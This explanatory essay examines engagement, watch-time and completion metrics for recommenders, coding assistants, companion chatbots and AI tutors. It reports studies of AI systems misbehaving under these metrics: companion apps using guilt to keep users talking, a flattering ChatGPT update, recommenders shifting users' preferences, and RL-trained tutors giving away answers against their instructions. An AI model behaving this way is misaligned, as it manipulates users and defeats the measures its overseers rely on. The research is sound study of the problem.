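*Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 80 percent of viewing hours on Netflix come through recommendations. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues, 2025) estimates how much viewing depends on their quality. It uses a statistical model of the choices of two million American users among about 7,000 titles to simulate weaker recommenders. Recommending titles at random would cut engagement by 16 percent, recommending whatever is popular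 by 12 percent, and returning to the kind of algorithm Netflix used ten years earlier by 4 percent.

The 16 percent suggests that much of the viewing credited to the recommender would have happened with a far worse one. It doesn't measure the effect of removing recommendations altogether, because random recommendations still show people titles.

Zielnicki and colleagues also compared the chance that someone watches a title Netflix has picked for them with the chance that an average user watches it without a recommendation. They attributed 51.3 percent of the gap to Netflix picking people who were already more likely to watch, 6.8 percent to the effect that showing the title would have on anyone, and 41.9 percent to recommendations working better on the people Netflix picked.

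The figures come from a model, but its predictions correlated well (0.86) with the results of a separate experiment in which Netflix randomly changed what it showed people. Netflix employed or paid everyone on the team. The team declines to make precise claims about how much users benefit, because that would depend on why a recommendation makes people more likely to watch, which the model doesn't specify.

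### Accepted code and slower work

A recommendation can change what someone does and still not help them. The best-known evidence on coding assistants comes from METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 developers who had worked on their projects for five years on average. The developers listed 246 real tasks, and for nearly all of these a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI tools. When they could, they mostly used Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, then among the best coding models.

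Before starting, the developers predicted that AI would cut the time per task by 24 percent. Afterwards, they believed it had cut the time by 20 percent. Tasks actually took 19 percent longer when AI was allowed (confidence interval 2 to 39 percent).

The developers accepted less than 44 percent of what the tools generated, and they still had work to do on the code they accepted. Three quarters said they read every line of AI-written code, and 56 percent said they often had to make major changes to it. In a sample of screen recordings from work where AI was allowed, they spent about 9 percent of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output. Under Tab's simplified reward, a 44 percent acceptance rate would earn an average of 0.19 per suggestion. A designer who looked only at that score would conclude that the tools were helping, but in this trial they slowed the developers down.

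The result also weakens the claim that real users are hard to fool. The experts were working on their own projects and had good reason to care about the outcome, but they still got the direction of the effect wrong. Users can tell when a tool call breaks, but they are much less able to judge how long a task would have taken without the tool, because they do each task only once.

But developers may benefit from the tool even when it slows them down. After the study, 69 percent of participants kept using Cursor, and some said that working with AI took less effort. If a designer's goal includes making the work easier, completion time is an incomplete measure too. The trial is also narrow in scope. Becker and colleagues found moderate evidence that AI slowed developers most on familiar tasks, and they say their results are consistent with large gains on small new projects or unfamiliar code.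 The trial compared a whole set of tools with none, before the Tab model of September 2025 existed, so it doesn't measure how well that model works.

### The 2026 follow-up

METR (2026) began a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. When AI was allowed, tasks took 18 percent less time for the ten developers who returned from the first study (confidence interval from 38 percent less to 9 percent more) and 4 percent less time for the 47 new developers (15 percent less to 9 percent more). Both intervals include zero change, so AI may have had no effect on task time in either group.

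The true gain was probably larger. Some developers declined to take part because they no longer wanted to do half their work without AI, and 30 to 50 percent of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do unaided. The experiment therefore tended to leave out the people and tasks that AI would help most. Lower pay, $50 an hour instead of $150, probably made this worse. METR thinks developers were likely faster with AI in early 2026 than a year before, but calls its data "only very weak evidence" on how much faster. The slowdown of 2025 is thus no longer a good guide to the effect of coding tools, and the gap between developers' perceived and actual speed is the more lasting result.

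Time saved is also not the same as value gained. In a survey METR (2026) published in May, respondents reported a median change of 3 times in their speed but 1.4 to 2 times in the value of their work. METR's staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group, possibly because they knew about the earlier gap between perceived and measured productivity.

Accepted code may also create work for other people. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, cites data from the company Faros AI on 22,000 developers. Individual output rose, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per code change rose several times faster. This evidence is much weaker than a trial, because teams that adopted AI may have changed in other ways. The review also misreports METR's follow-up, describing the original group's estimate as essentially unchanged when it had moved from 19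 percent slower to 18 percent faster. Still, an accept rate wouldn't measure this extra work, because the person who accepts the code often isn't the one who reviews or repairs it.

### Users who become easier to predict

A recommender can also raise its score by changing who uses it or what they want. Suppose it is scored on how accurately it predicts clicks. It is right 95 percent of the time for 50 users with simple tastes and 55 percent of the time for another 50 with varied tastes, so its overall accuracy is 75 percent. If its choices bore the second group so much that 40 of them leave, its accuracy rises to 88 percent, even though it predicts no one's clicks any better.

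Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, studied this possibility in a small simulation of a news site. Showing a simulated user an article increased their interest in its topic, and users came back more or less often depending on how much the top article interested them. The researchers built in both effects, so the experiment can't show that real users behave this way. They wanted to know whether the training method could make the change in users larger.

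The ordinary recommender learned only to predict the current click. Other runs used population-based training, in which 20 recommenders learned side by side and copies of the most accurate ones regularly replaced the least accurate. Accuracy then improved faster, but the mix of users and their interests also shifted faster, and interests moved further overall. Copying the most accurate recommenders favours those whose earlier choices left them with more predictable users, even though none was trained to look ahead. The extra shift appeared only above 60 percent accuracy, which suggests that a weak recommender may pass a check that a stronger one would fail.

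The researchers also tried moving each recommender between separate groups of users, so that it wouldn't benefit from the people it had changed. This worked in two simpler tests but not in the news simulation.

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, studied recommenders trained to increase engagement over a long period. Training directly rewards such a system for moving people towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. In tests with simulated users, a recommender trained by reinforcement learning moved all the users' preferences towards the same point. A recommender that optimized only current engagement did the same to a lesser degree.

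Engagement can't reveal this, because users whose tastes have changed are enjoying what they get. The researchers therefore compare each user's preferences with those they would have developed under a random recommender, which stands in for having no recommender. At each step they calculate

shift = value of the chosen item to the user as they are now − its value to the user as they would have been

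and add up the results. If someone now values an item at 0.9 and would otherwise have valued it at 0.3, that step contributes 0.6. A designer can estimate the total before release, using a model trained on past behaviour, and subtract it from the reward. In the simulation, a recommender trained with this penalty avoided the manipulative behaviour and still produced engagement. The penalty is deliberately cautious, so it would also count against a recommender that had introduced someone to music they came to love.

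Both studies used simulated people, though evidence from real people supports some of their assumptions. For example, Krueger and colleagues cite an experiment in which seeing a false news story made people more likely to believe it later. But Carroll and colleagues wrote in 2022 that nobody had yet measured how much recommenders manipulate preferences in practice.

The newer Netflix experiment covers real people but wasn't designed to settle this question. Aridor and colleagues compared a recommender updated for 60 days with a frozen version, across 8.5 million subscribers. The updates increased both total viewing and the share of viewing that came from recommendations. Either better matching or users' growing willingness to take whatever the service offers would explain these increases. The researchers' explanation relies on better matching, and their model assumes that a recommendation's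 influence on users stays constant over the 60 days.

Coding assistants could change their users too. Becker and colleagues suggest, without direct evidence, that relying on AI may weaken developers' ability to work without it. If so, even the counterfactual effect can mislead. Suppose a task takes a developer 60 minutes alone and 50 with the assistant, a saving of 10. A year later it still takes 50 minutes with the assistant, but the developer is out of practice and would need 80 alone. A trial would now measure a saving of 30 minutes, 20 of them due to lost skill.

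## Time spent as the measure for video feeds and chatbots

A click shows that someone chose a recommendation, but not whether they got anything from it. A company can instead measure how long people stay after the click. Time looks like the better measure because few people spend twenty minutes on something they dislike when they can leave. YouTube switched to measuring time in 2012 for roughly this reason, and later found that time alone was not enough.

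### From views to watch time to surveys

YouTube's early recommendations aimed to maximize views. According to YouTube's *Why We Focus on Watch Time* (2012), this rewarded videos that attracted clicks, such as those with thumbnails showing cleavage, whether or not anyone kept watching. Cristos Goodrow, YouTube's vice-president of engineering, gives another example in *On YouTube's recommendation system* (2021). A viewer who wants highlights of a Wimbledon match clicks on a video that seems to offer them, but finds a person in a bedroom talking about the match. The next suggestion is another fan talking. If the viewer tries five such videos before finding the highlights, YouTube counts six views, where a good recommendation would have produced one.

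In March 2012 YouTube changed its suggested videos to favour watch time, and that autumn it began to do the same in search. The system now favoured videos that increased a viewer's total watch time, including time spent on whatever they watched next. Views immediately fell by 20 percent, while total watch time rose. YouTube took the rise as a sign that viewers were happier, and noted that it would also bring video makers more revenue.

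Misleading thumbnails are much less effective under this measure, because a viewer who expected tennis leaves the bedroom video within seconds. But video makers soon adapted to it too. Some shortened their videos so that viewers would watch a larger share of them, and others lengthened theirs to collect more minutes. YouTube warned that both tactics could backfire, since a short video doesn't necessarily lead to a long session and viewers abandon a sketch that drags on.

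Watch time also didn't measure whether viewing was worthwhile, so random videos could count as much as language lessons. Goodrow writes that he has sometimes stayed up late watching random videos when he could have been learning a language on YouTube.

YouTube therefore added surveys that ask viewers to rate a video from one to five stars. Only videos rated four or five stars count towards what the company calls valued watchtime. Suppose one viewer watches 60 minutes of video but gives high ratings to only 20 minutes of it, while another watches 30 minutes and rates all of it highly. The second viewer has less watch time but more valued watchtime.

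Viewers don't rate most of the videos they watch, so a machine-learning model predicts the ratings they would have given. YouTube keeps some real ratings out of the model's training data to check the predictions. Even an accurate prediction measures only satisfaction, and Goodrow points out that someone may be very satisfied with a video claiming that the Earth is flat. For news and information, YouTube also uses human evaluators' judgements of a video's reliability.

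YouTube used the surveys alongside the older signals. Fortune (2019) reported that YouTube wouldn't say whether it had abandoned watch time, but clicks and watch time were still on Goodrow's list in 2021. YouTube's current help page names long-term viewer satisfaction as a goal.

### Two minutes or twenty

Suppose two helpers can each fix a broken printer, one in two minutes and the other in twenty. The printer's owner would prefer the faster repair. But if the helpers' employer measures them by time spent with customers, the slow one scores ten times as much for the same repair, and the quick one would have to attract ten times as many repairs to match that score.

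Time spent can also rise because stopping is harder. Autoplay starts the next video unless the viewer stops it, so a viewer who falls asleep keeps adding minutes. People may also spend more time because they are getting more of what they came for, as when someone watches a good film to the end. Any of these causes could produce the same number in a company's records, and an agent rewarded for minutes will learn to bring about whichever is easiest.

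Time spent watching a film is close to what the viewer wants from it, while time spent repairing a printer is something the user wants to minimize. A chatbot may provide entertainment in one conversation and help with a repair in the next, so the total time people spend with it is especially hard to interpret.

### A guest and a bowl of crisps

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) presents a mathematical model of an online platform that wants its users to be happy but can observe only how long they stay. The paper introduces the model with the example of a party guest who eats nearly all the crisps in a bowl within reach. The host, making the same mistake as the platform, concludes that the guest wants more and refills the bowl, when the guest was hoping someone would take it away.

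Each user in the model has a deliberate self and an impulsive self. The deliberate self decides whether to visit and has a limited appetite for what the platform offers. The impulsive self responds only to the current item. If that item appeals to it, the user goes straight on to the next one, whatever the deliberate self wants. Four numbers describe the situation:

- *v* is the average value to the deliberate self of an item it still wants.
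- *W* is the value of spending the same time elsewhere.
- *q* is the probability, after each item, that the deliberate self wants another.
- *p* is the probability that an item hooks the impulsive self, which the researchers call its moreishness.

The deliberate self wants 1/(1 − *q*) items on average and gains *v* − *W* from each. After that, the user continues only while the impulsive self stays hooked, which adds *p*/(1 − *p*) items on average. These extra items bring no value and cost *W* each. So for a user who visits,

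average session length = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

average net value = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

If the net value would be negative, the deliberate self stays away and both numbers are 0. The table shows the results for *v* = 2 and *W* = 1.

| Feed | *q* | *p* | Items per session | Net value to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Holds the deliberate self's interest longer | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
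| Somewhat moreish | 0.8 | 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| More moreish | 0.8 | 0.75 | 8 | 2 |
| Very moreish | 0.8 | 0.833 | 10 | 0 |
| Extremely moreish | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |

Two of these feeds have sessions of ten items. One is worth 10 to the user and the other is worth nothing, but a platform that recorded only session length would rate them equally.

The main result is that when a platform can change only the moreishness of its content, the setting that produces the longest sessions leaves the user with a net value of exactly zero. Increasing moreishness lengthens sessions as long as a visit is still worth something to the user, so a platform that maximizes time keeps increasing it until the user is about to quit. Any further increase makes the user stop visiting. The platform's records would show steady growth until the user suddenly left.

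Moreish content may also be more enjoyable, so it isn't always bad for the user. Suppose the value of each item rises with moreishness, so that *v* = 2 + 0.8*p*. As *p* goes from 0 to 0.5, the session lengthens from 5 items to 6, and its net value also rises from 5 to 6. Beyond that, sessions keep growing, to a maximum of nearly 14 items, but their net value falls, again reaching zero at the maximum. A company could therefore have good evidence that longer sessions once helped its users and still harm them by lengthening sessions further.

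The model rests on the assumptions that what the deliberate self wants is what the person really wants, and that users can judge roughly what a visit is worth to them. It shows how time spent and value could diverge, but has no data on how often they do.

### What Twitter users said they wanted

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) surveyed 806 Twitter (now X) users in the United States in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown each person. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed, and mixed the two sets in random order. Participants then answered questions about each tweet, including whether they wanted to see others like it.

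Twitter's ranking predicted replies, reposts and other kinds of engagement, as well as whether someone would linger on a tweet for at least two minutes. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent longer on the site with this ranking than with a chronological feed.

The table gives the main differences between the ranked tweets and the chronological ones, in standard deviations. A difference of 0.06 is very small, and one of 0.75 is large.

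| What participants rated | Ranked minus chronological |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed in political tweets | +0.75 |
| Hostility towards a political out-group | +0.24 |
| Anger the reader felt | +0.27 |
| Happiness the reader felt | +0.12 |
| Wish to see more such tweets, all topics | +0.06 |
| Wish to see more such tweets, politics only | −0.18 |

Overall, users slightly preferred the ranked tweets. For political tweets, they preferred the chronological ones, even though the ranking was better at keeping people on the site. The researchers had expected the ranked tweets to leave readers happier and less angry, because companies test whether their rankings bring users back, but readers felt both happier and angrier.

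The researchers also sorted each person's tweets by the answers to the preference question and kept the top ten. This reduced anger and hostility, but mostly because people had rejected tweets from the opposing political side and attacks on their own side. Attacks on the opposing side remained about as common. So asking people what they want can correct an engagement measure but also introduce a new bias. Breaking ties in favour of less hostile tweets avoided much of this problem.

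Each participant had only about twenty tweets to choose from, and participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general. The study covers the ranking at one moment in 2023 and can't show lasting effects. Milli and colleagues cite a longer experiment on Facebook and Instagram in which the ranking had no significant effect on political hostility.

### The case for counting time

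A company can record time for every user at almost no cost. Surveys reach only some users, and Milli and colleagues acknowledge that platforms rarely observe what people say they want. Time is also harder to fake than a click, because a false title can get someone to click but can't by itself keep them there for ten minutes.

In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, time spent works as a measure if the impulsive self plays no part and the value of each item stays the same, because a longer session then means a happier user. They compare such content to salad, which a host can safely keep refilling.

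YouTube also reports that watch time rose by 0.5 percent over two and a half months when it demoted salacious and tabloid-style videos. The effect is small, and the figure comes from a post defending the company's recommendations, but it is evidence that trashy material does not always hold people longest.

### Chatbots that prolong the goodbye

A video feed chooses among existing videos, while a chatbot writes each reply and can write one that serves only to keep the user talking. The incentive to prolong conversations is strongest in companion apps, which offer a chatbot as a friend or partner and usually earn money from advertising, subscriptions or extra features.

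The company behind Chai, one of these apps, published its method in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023). It labelled a chatbot's reply 1 if the user sent another message and 0 if not, then trained a reward model on these labels. The chatbot wrote several candidate replies to each message, and the user saw the one the reward model scored highest. The chatbot itself stayed the same. Compared with using no reward model, versions of this approach lengthened conversations by up to 70 percent and raised the number of users who came back by more than 30 percent.

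Under this labelling, the last reply in every conversation gets a 0, so a plain goodbye counts as a failure and a remark that makes the user answer counts as a success.

De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, tested how companion apps respond to a goodbye. They had a language model play the user, chat for four exchanges and then say it was leaving, 200 times on each of six apps. On five of the apps, an average of 37.4 percent of the replies used emotional pressure, such as guilt or a hint that the user would miss something. The rate ranged from 13.5 percent on Chai to 59 percent on PolyBuzz. The sixth app, a wellness product called Flourish, produced no such replies. The audit doesn't show whether training on engagement caused the behaviour. Chai had the lowest rate of the five even though its published method trains on engagement,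 and a chatbot could also learn to respond this way from fiction or from its instructions.

The researchers then tested how these replies affected people. After a 15-minute chat, 1,161 adults said goodbye and received one of six replies. Those who got a neutral farewell stayed another 16 seconds on average and sent 0.23 more messages. When the chatbot said it wanted to tell them one more thing, people stayed an average of 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages. Pleading and pretending to grab the user's arm also prolonged the chat, though less effectively.

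Curiosity and anger explained these increases, while enjoyment explained none of them. Among the people who kept writing and whose conversations the researchers read, 75 percent repeated that they wanted to leave. A reward based on time or messages would count these attempts to leave as a success. But in a later experiment, the same tactics made people more inclined to stop using the app, so a company that counted return visits might have a reason to avoid such tactics.

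### Do return visits escape the problem?

OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025) rejects time spent and clicks as measures of success. The company says it cares more about whether people leave having done what they came to do, and that less time in the product is often a sign that it worked. It also says it pays attention to whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, because this shows that ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to.

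Counting return visits fixes part of the problem. The printer's owner will probably call the helper who took two minutes next time. *Learning from a Generative AI Predecessor* (2024), a study of Microsoft's chatbot Zo, found that people who had very long sessions tended to have fewer sessions, so measuring session length and counting returns can lead to different conclusions. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, the deliberate self decides whether to visit, which makes a visit better evidence of value than a long session.

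But a visit shows only that the user expects to gain something from it. In the table above, the user comes back whether a session is worth 10 or 2. A helper can get a second visit by leaving half the repair for tomorrow, and an assistant can get many by making people less able to manage without it. Notifications and habit can also bring people back without a deliberate decision. At Chai, selecting replies to keep conversations going also raised retention, so a designer couldn't tell from a rise in return visits that the chatbot had become clingy.

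OpenAI's experience shows this weakness. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times article based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, reports that by April 2025 the rate at which people returned to ChatGPT daily or weekly had become an important measure. That month OpenAI tested several candidate updates on users, who preferred one called HH and were more likely to come back to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that HH was too eager to keep conversations going and to praise the user. OpenAI released it anyway on 25 April, and two days later decided to withdraw it after users complained of absurd flattery.

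OpenAI traced the flattery to training that gave too much weight to exchanges users had liked, not to a reward for getting users to return. The return rate failed as a check here because it was higher for the version that the company soon had to withdraw.

An average return rate can also hide serious harm to a small group. OpenAI later estimated that 0.07 percent of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, which would be about 560,000 people. If they all left, or all began to return every day, the overall rate would change by at most 0.07 percentage points. The estimate doesn't show that ChatGPT caused these signs.

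In October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told employees that the newer, safer version wasn't connecting with users. A memo set a goal of 5 percent more daily users by the end of the year. This goal is consistent with the company's August statement, which had presented return visits as a sign of usefulness, but it turns that sign into a target.

The evidence suggests that heavy chatbot use is harmful, but the evidence that it causes the harm is mostly weak. In a joint study by OpenAI and MIT, the people who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average, but people who are already struggling may also use it more. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed people over time and accounted for their earlier well-being. Greater use at the start predicted greater use later, which was associated with slightly lower well-being. These indirect associations between initial use and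 well-being were only 0.02 to 0.03 on a standardized scale, and there was no significant direct association. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026), a study of people whose chatbot conversations had become delusional, messages expressing romantic interest predicted that the rest of the conversation would last more than twice as long. This is also a correlation, but a designer who measured only length could mistake these conversations for some of the chatbot's best.

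Researchers can read the replies instead of relying on either count. In *EUDAIMONIA*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) define an engagement hook as any tactic that extends a conversation, encourages return visits or fosters dependency beyond what the user asked for. They tested 26 language models for hooks and eight other faults, such as flattery and claims to have feelings. The lowest failure rate across all nine faults fell from 27.2 percent for GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, to 13.8 percent for Grok-4.7, released in September. The researchers selected or rewrote the test messages to provoke these faults, so the rates in ordinary use are probably lower.

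### The 2026 verdict against Meta and YouTube

Courts have begun to consider whether companies are responsible for designs that keep people on a platform. In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury decided the first of more than 1,500 similar cases to reach trial. A 20-year-old woman said that YouTube and Meta's Instagram had hooked her as a child and damaged her mental health. Duffy (2026) reports in *Meta and YouTube found liable in social media addiction trial* that the jury found both companies had designed their platforms negligently, knew the design was dangerous, failed to warn of the risks and caused her substantial harm.

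The jury awarded $3 million in compensation, 70 percent of it from Meta, and another $3 million in punitive damages. Meta and Google, which owns YouTube, denied the claims. Google said it would appeal, arguing that YouTube is a streaming platform, not a social media site. In June a judge refused to overturn the verdict, according to MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026).

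The verdict concerns one person and whole products, so it doesn't establish that ranking by time caused her injuries. Free Press Journal's *Meta & YouTube Found Guilty In Landmark Social Media Addiction Trial* (2026) lists autoplay and recommendation algorithms among the features she blamed. It also describes an internal Meta document showing that 11-year-olds were four times as likely to return to Instagram as to competing apps. That would be an excellent result if measured by return visits, even though Instagram's rules required users to be at least 13.

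## Content completion as the measure for teaching software

Teaching software should leave learners able to use what they learned later, without help. For example, a lesson on fractions has worked if the learner can add 1/3 and 1/4 a month later without the software. Counting finished lessons seems closer to measuring this than counting minutes, because a learner who finishes a course has at least seen all the material, but it doesn't measure whether the learner can still use that material afterward.

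The software can't measure whether a learner will be able to do a sum next month, but it can record when each learner reaches the last screen, at no extra cost. Companies also have commercial reasons to want learners to finish smoothly. Edtech Insiders' *Balancing the Equation* notes that companies often have incentives to maximize use and satisfaction and to reduce friction, while the design that teaches best often frustrates students in the moment.

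### Four ways to get more lessons finished

Suppose the software counts a lesson as complete when the learner has answered all its fraction problems correctly. A teaching agent rewarded for completed lessons has several ways to raise the count without teaching anything:

- It can set easier problems, such as 1/4 + 2/4, which needs no common denominator.
- It can shorten the lesson from five problems to two.
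- It can give hints until only 4/12 + 3/12 is left.
- It can tell the learner to type 7/12.

A designer can't forbid these, because good teachers do all of them at times. A struggling learner may need an easier problem or a full worked solution. But the log records the lesson as completed whether a hint helped the learner work out the answer or gave it away.

Counting completions can also discourage useful teaching. Some mathematics software adds similar problems after a mistake so students practise the step they got wrong. *When the Finish Line Moves* raises the possibility that students then see the end of the assignment moving away and become less willing to finish. An agent rewarded for completion would have a reason to skip the extra practice even if it helped students learn.

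### Two tutors and a test a month later

Imagine two tutoring programs that teach the same course to similar groups of learners. Everyone takes a test before the course and an equivalent one a month after it. The learning gain is the second score minus the first. The normalised gain divides this by the most the learner could have gained:

normalised gain = (score after − score before) / (maximum score − score before)

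| | Tutor A | Tutor B |
|---|---|---|
| Lessons completed | 95% | 60% |
| Average score before, out of 100 | 40 | 40 |
| Average score a month later | 43 | 52 |
| Learning gain | 3 | 12 |
| Normalised gain | 0.05 | 0.20 |

A designer who counts completed lessons would choose tutor A. Either kind of gain selects tutor B, whose learners gained four times as much.

The two gains can disagree when learners start from different levels. Someone who goes from 40 to 52 gains 12 points and has a normalised gain of 0.2, while someone who goes from 90 to 96 gains 6 points but has a normalised gain of 0.6. A designer who compares similar groups, as here, doesn't have to choose between the two gains.

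Everyone who started the course has to take the second test, including those who gave up. Otherwise a tutor could raise its average by driving away the learners who were doing badly.

### School mathematics with and without GPT-4

A field experiment at a Turkish high school shows how much scores earned with help can differ from what students learn. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports the experiment, which gave nearly a thousand students different kinds of access to OpenAI's language model GPT-4. The preprint, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, describes four 90-minute sessions in the autumn of 2023. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic, students worked on practice problems, and finally they took an exam without notes or laptops.

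Only the practice period differed between classes. Some classes had only their books and notes. Others also had GPT Base, a chat window much like ChatGPT, or GPT Tutor, which used the same model with instructions to give hints and withhold the answer. GPT Tutor also had the correct solutions and teachers' notes on common mistakes. The table gives the average score without AI and adds the estimated effect of each tool.

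| Help during practice | Practice score | Exam score |
|---|---|---|
| Books and notes only | 28% | 32% |
| GPT Base | 42% | 27% |
| GPT Tutor | 65% | 32% |

GPT Base raised practice scores by 48 percent but lowered exam scores by 17 percent. GPT Tutor more than doubled practice scores but made no detectable difference to exam scores. A school that looked only at practice scores would have ranked both tools far above books.

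Practice scores differ from completion, but software can log both immediately, while students still have help available. The students' own impressions wouldn't have corrected these measures, because those with GPT Base didn't think they had learned less, and those with GPT Tutor thought they had done significantly better on the exam.

Bastani and colleagues attribute the harm to students using GPT Base as a crutch. Their most common message to it was "What is the answer?", and when the researchers asked it the same question repeatedly, it answered correctly only 51 percent of the time. Logical errors in its answers cut practice scores steeply but hardly affected scores on the matching exam problems. This pattern looks more like copying than studying, because students who had studied the wrong answers would presumably have repeated the errors in the exam.

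Students took the exam in the same session, so the experiment measured their unaided performance but not what they remembered weeks later. Unlike GPT Base, GPT Tutor had the correct answers and withheld them, so it is hard to say how much each difference contributed to its advantage.

### Completed training and phishing emails

Employers often have to show that staff have finished their security training. Ho, Mirian and colleagues, in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, tested whether finishing it changed employees' behaviour. They analysed data on 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health, a medical centre that sent staff a fake phishing email in each of eight months of 2023. Employees who clicked the link failed the test.

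On average, 83.7 percent of employees were up to date with a required annual course. Those who had finished it recently clicked about as often as those who had finished it long before, with the odds of clicking changing by a factor of 0.998 for each extra 30 days since the course. This comparison would miss a benefit that never faded, since everyone had been assigned the course. But in earlier studies, improvements on security quizzes disappeared within months, so if the course was useful, recent finishers should have clicked at least slightly less often.

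The hospital also tested short lessons that appeared as soon as someone clicked a fake link. It randomly assigned employees to one of four lessons or to a control group, which saw only an error page. The groups with lessons failed 1.7 percentage points less often on average. More than half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds, and fewer than 24 percent of users formally completed the material.

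People formally completed a lesson by pressing an "acknowledge" button at the end. Among those who did, people with an interactive lesson were 19 percent less likely to click on a later fake email, while people who completed more of the static pages were more likely to click. The log would record both lessons as completed. Neither result shows that the lessons caused the difference, because people who choose to finish a lesson may already differ from those who close it.

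The choice of email affected click rates far more than the training did. Fewer than 2 percent of recipients clicked on the least tempting email, while 30.8 percent clicked on one about vacation policy. An employer without a control group could therefore report a large improvement by sending less tempting emails later in the year, which is like setting easier problems on a test.

### Tutors trained by reinforcement learning

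Since the 1960s, researchers have tried to use reinforcement learning and related methods to choose what a student should study next. In a 2019 review, *Where's the Reward?*, Shayan Doroudi, Vincent Aleven and Emma Brunskill found that over half of the experiments comparing such methods with simpler ones reported a significant improvement. Language models have since made it possible to train what the tutor says as well.

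Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025), in *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, trained a tutor with 7 billion parameters in conversations with a second language model that acted as the student. After each conversation, the simulated student tried the same problem several times. The reward was

share of attempts solved − λ × (1 if a judge rejects the conversation, otherwise 0)

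The judges checked whether the tutor had given away the answer and whether it had been helpful. λ sets the size of the penalty.

Suppose students solve 90 percent of attempts when the software gives them the answer and 60 percent when it guides them. With no penalty, giving the answer scores 0.9 and guiding scores 0.6. With a penalty of λ = 0.5, giving the answer scores 0.4 if the judges catch every case. If they catch half, it averages 0.65, which is again higher than guiding, so the penalty has to be large enough to make up for the cases they miss.

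| Tutor | Rise in student's solve rate (points) | Conversations giving away the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 11.3 | 29.3% |
| Trained with no penalty | 36.2 | 89.5% |
| Trained with λ = 0.75 | 25.3 | 10.6% |
| Trained with λ = 1.5 | 21.2 | 5.4% |
| LearnLM 2.0 Flash, a commercial tutor | 4.3 | 0.9% |

Training on solved problems alone tripled how often tutors gave the answer away. Tutors with little or no penalty also learned to leave a fragment such as "2+3=?" for the student to finish, even when their instructions told them not to. The commercial tutor almost never gave an answer away, but its simulated students improved very little. Withholding the answer isn't enough to make a tutor good, at least by this test.

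The test favours tutors that give the answer, because the student repeats the same problem with the tutor's words still in view. In *The Assistance Dilemma*, Macina, Kapur and Sachan (2026) instead give their simulated student a new problem with the same structure, such as one with different numbers, and let it see only what it wrote itself during the lesson. The reward is the normalised gain, a formula they credit to Richard Hake's 1998 survey of physics teaching. A tutor that makes a false statement or hands over the solution gets a fixed penalty instead, however much the student improved.

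The penalty still made a difference under this test, even though a copied answer to one problem doesn't solve another. A 4-billion-parameter tutor trained without the penalty gave away the solution in 61 percent of conversations, compared with 31 percent for one trained with it. The simulated students' gains were almost the same, 0.23 and 0.25. Macina and colleagues explain that their student improves about as much whether it works out a solution or copies it. Giving away the solution no longer earned extra reward, but it didn't reduce the reward either, so training without the penalty did nothing to discourage it.

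These results come from one training run per version, but they show that a learning gain can be a poor proxy when the learner is simulated. On the Turkish exam, students who had a guarded tutor scored differently from those who could ask for answers, while this simulated test barely distinguished the two tutors.

When Macina and colleagues tested the 2025 tutor, it gave away the solution in 83 percent of conversations. Much of the increase over the original results must come from the change of test, because the untrained model's rate also rose, from 29 to 93 percent. The newer rule also counts hints that leave only trivial work as giveaways. The giveaway rate therefore depends heavily on who judges the conversations and what they count.

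Under the newer reward, the largest tutor model also stopped asking students to work independently. Human tutors withdraw help over a series of problems, but each training conversation covered only one, so the model was never rewarded for doing this. But it more than doubled how often it asked students to justify their reasoning, although this wasn't part of the reward.

Other projects use different signals. *Training LLM-based Tutors to Improve Student Learning Outcomes in Dialogues* (2025) trains a tutor to make the student's next reply more likely to be correct while following principles of good teaching. Without those principles, the tutor could easily get a correct reply by giving the student the answer. *PEARL* (Chang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a reward model that scores both teaching quality and correctness.

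*Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, by Chung, Zhang and colleagues, is a better source of evidence from real students. The researchers ran a five-month Python course in ten Taipei high schools. An algorithm chose the difficulty of each practice problem for a random half of the students, while the other half worked through a fixed sequence from easy to hard. Both groups had the same chatbot, which avoided giving answers until a student had made a substantial effort. The 770 students in the analysis took a written exam in person, without AI, and the students whose problems the algorithm chose scored 0.15 standard deviations higher.

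The analysis excluded students who dropped out, though dropout rates didn't differ significantly between the groups. As The Hechinger Report points out, the students were volunteers and many were highly motivated, so the algorithm may work less well for students who are behind at school.

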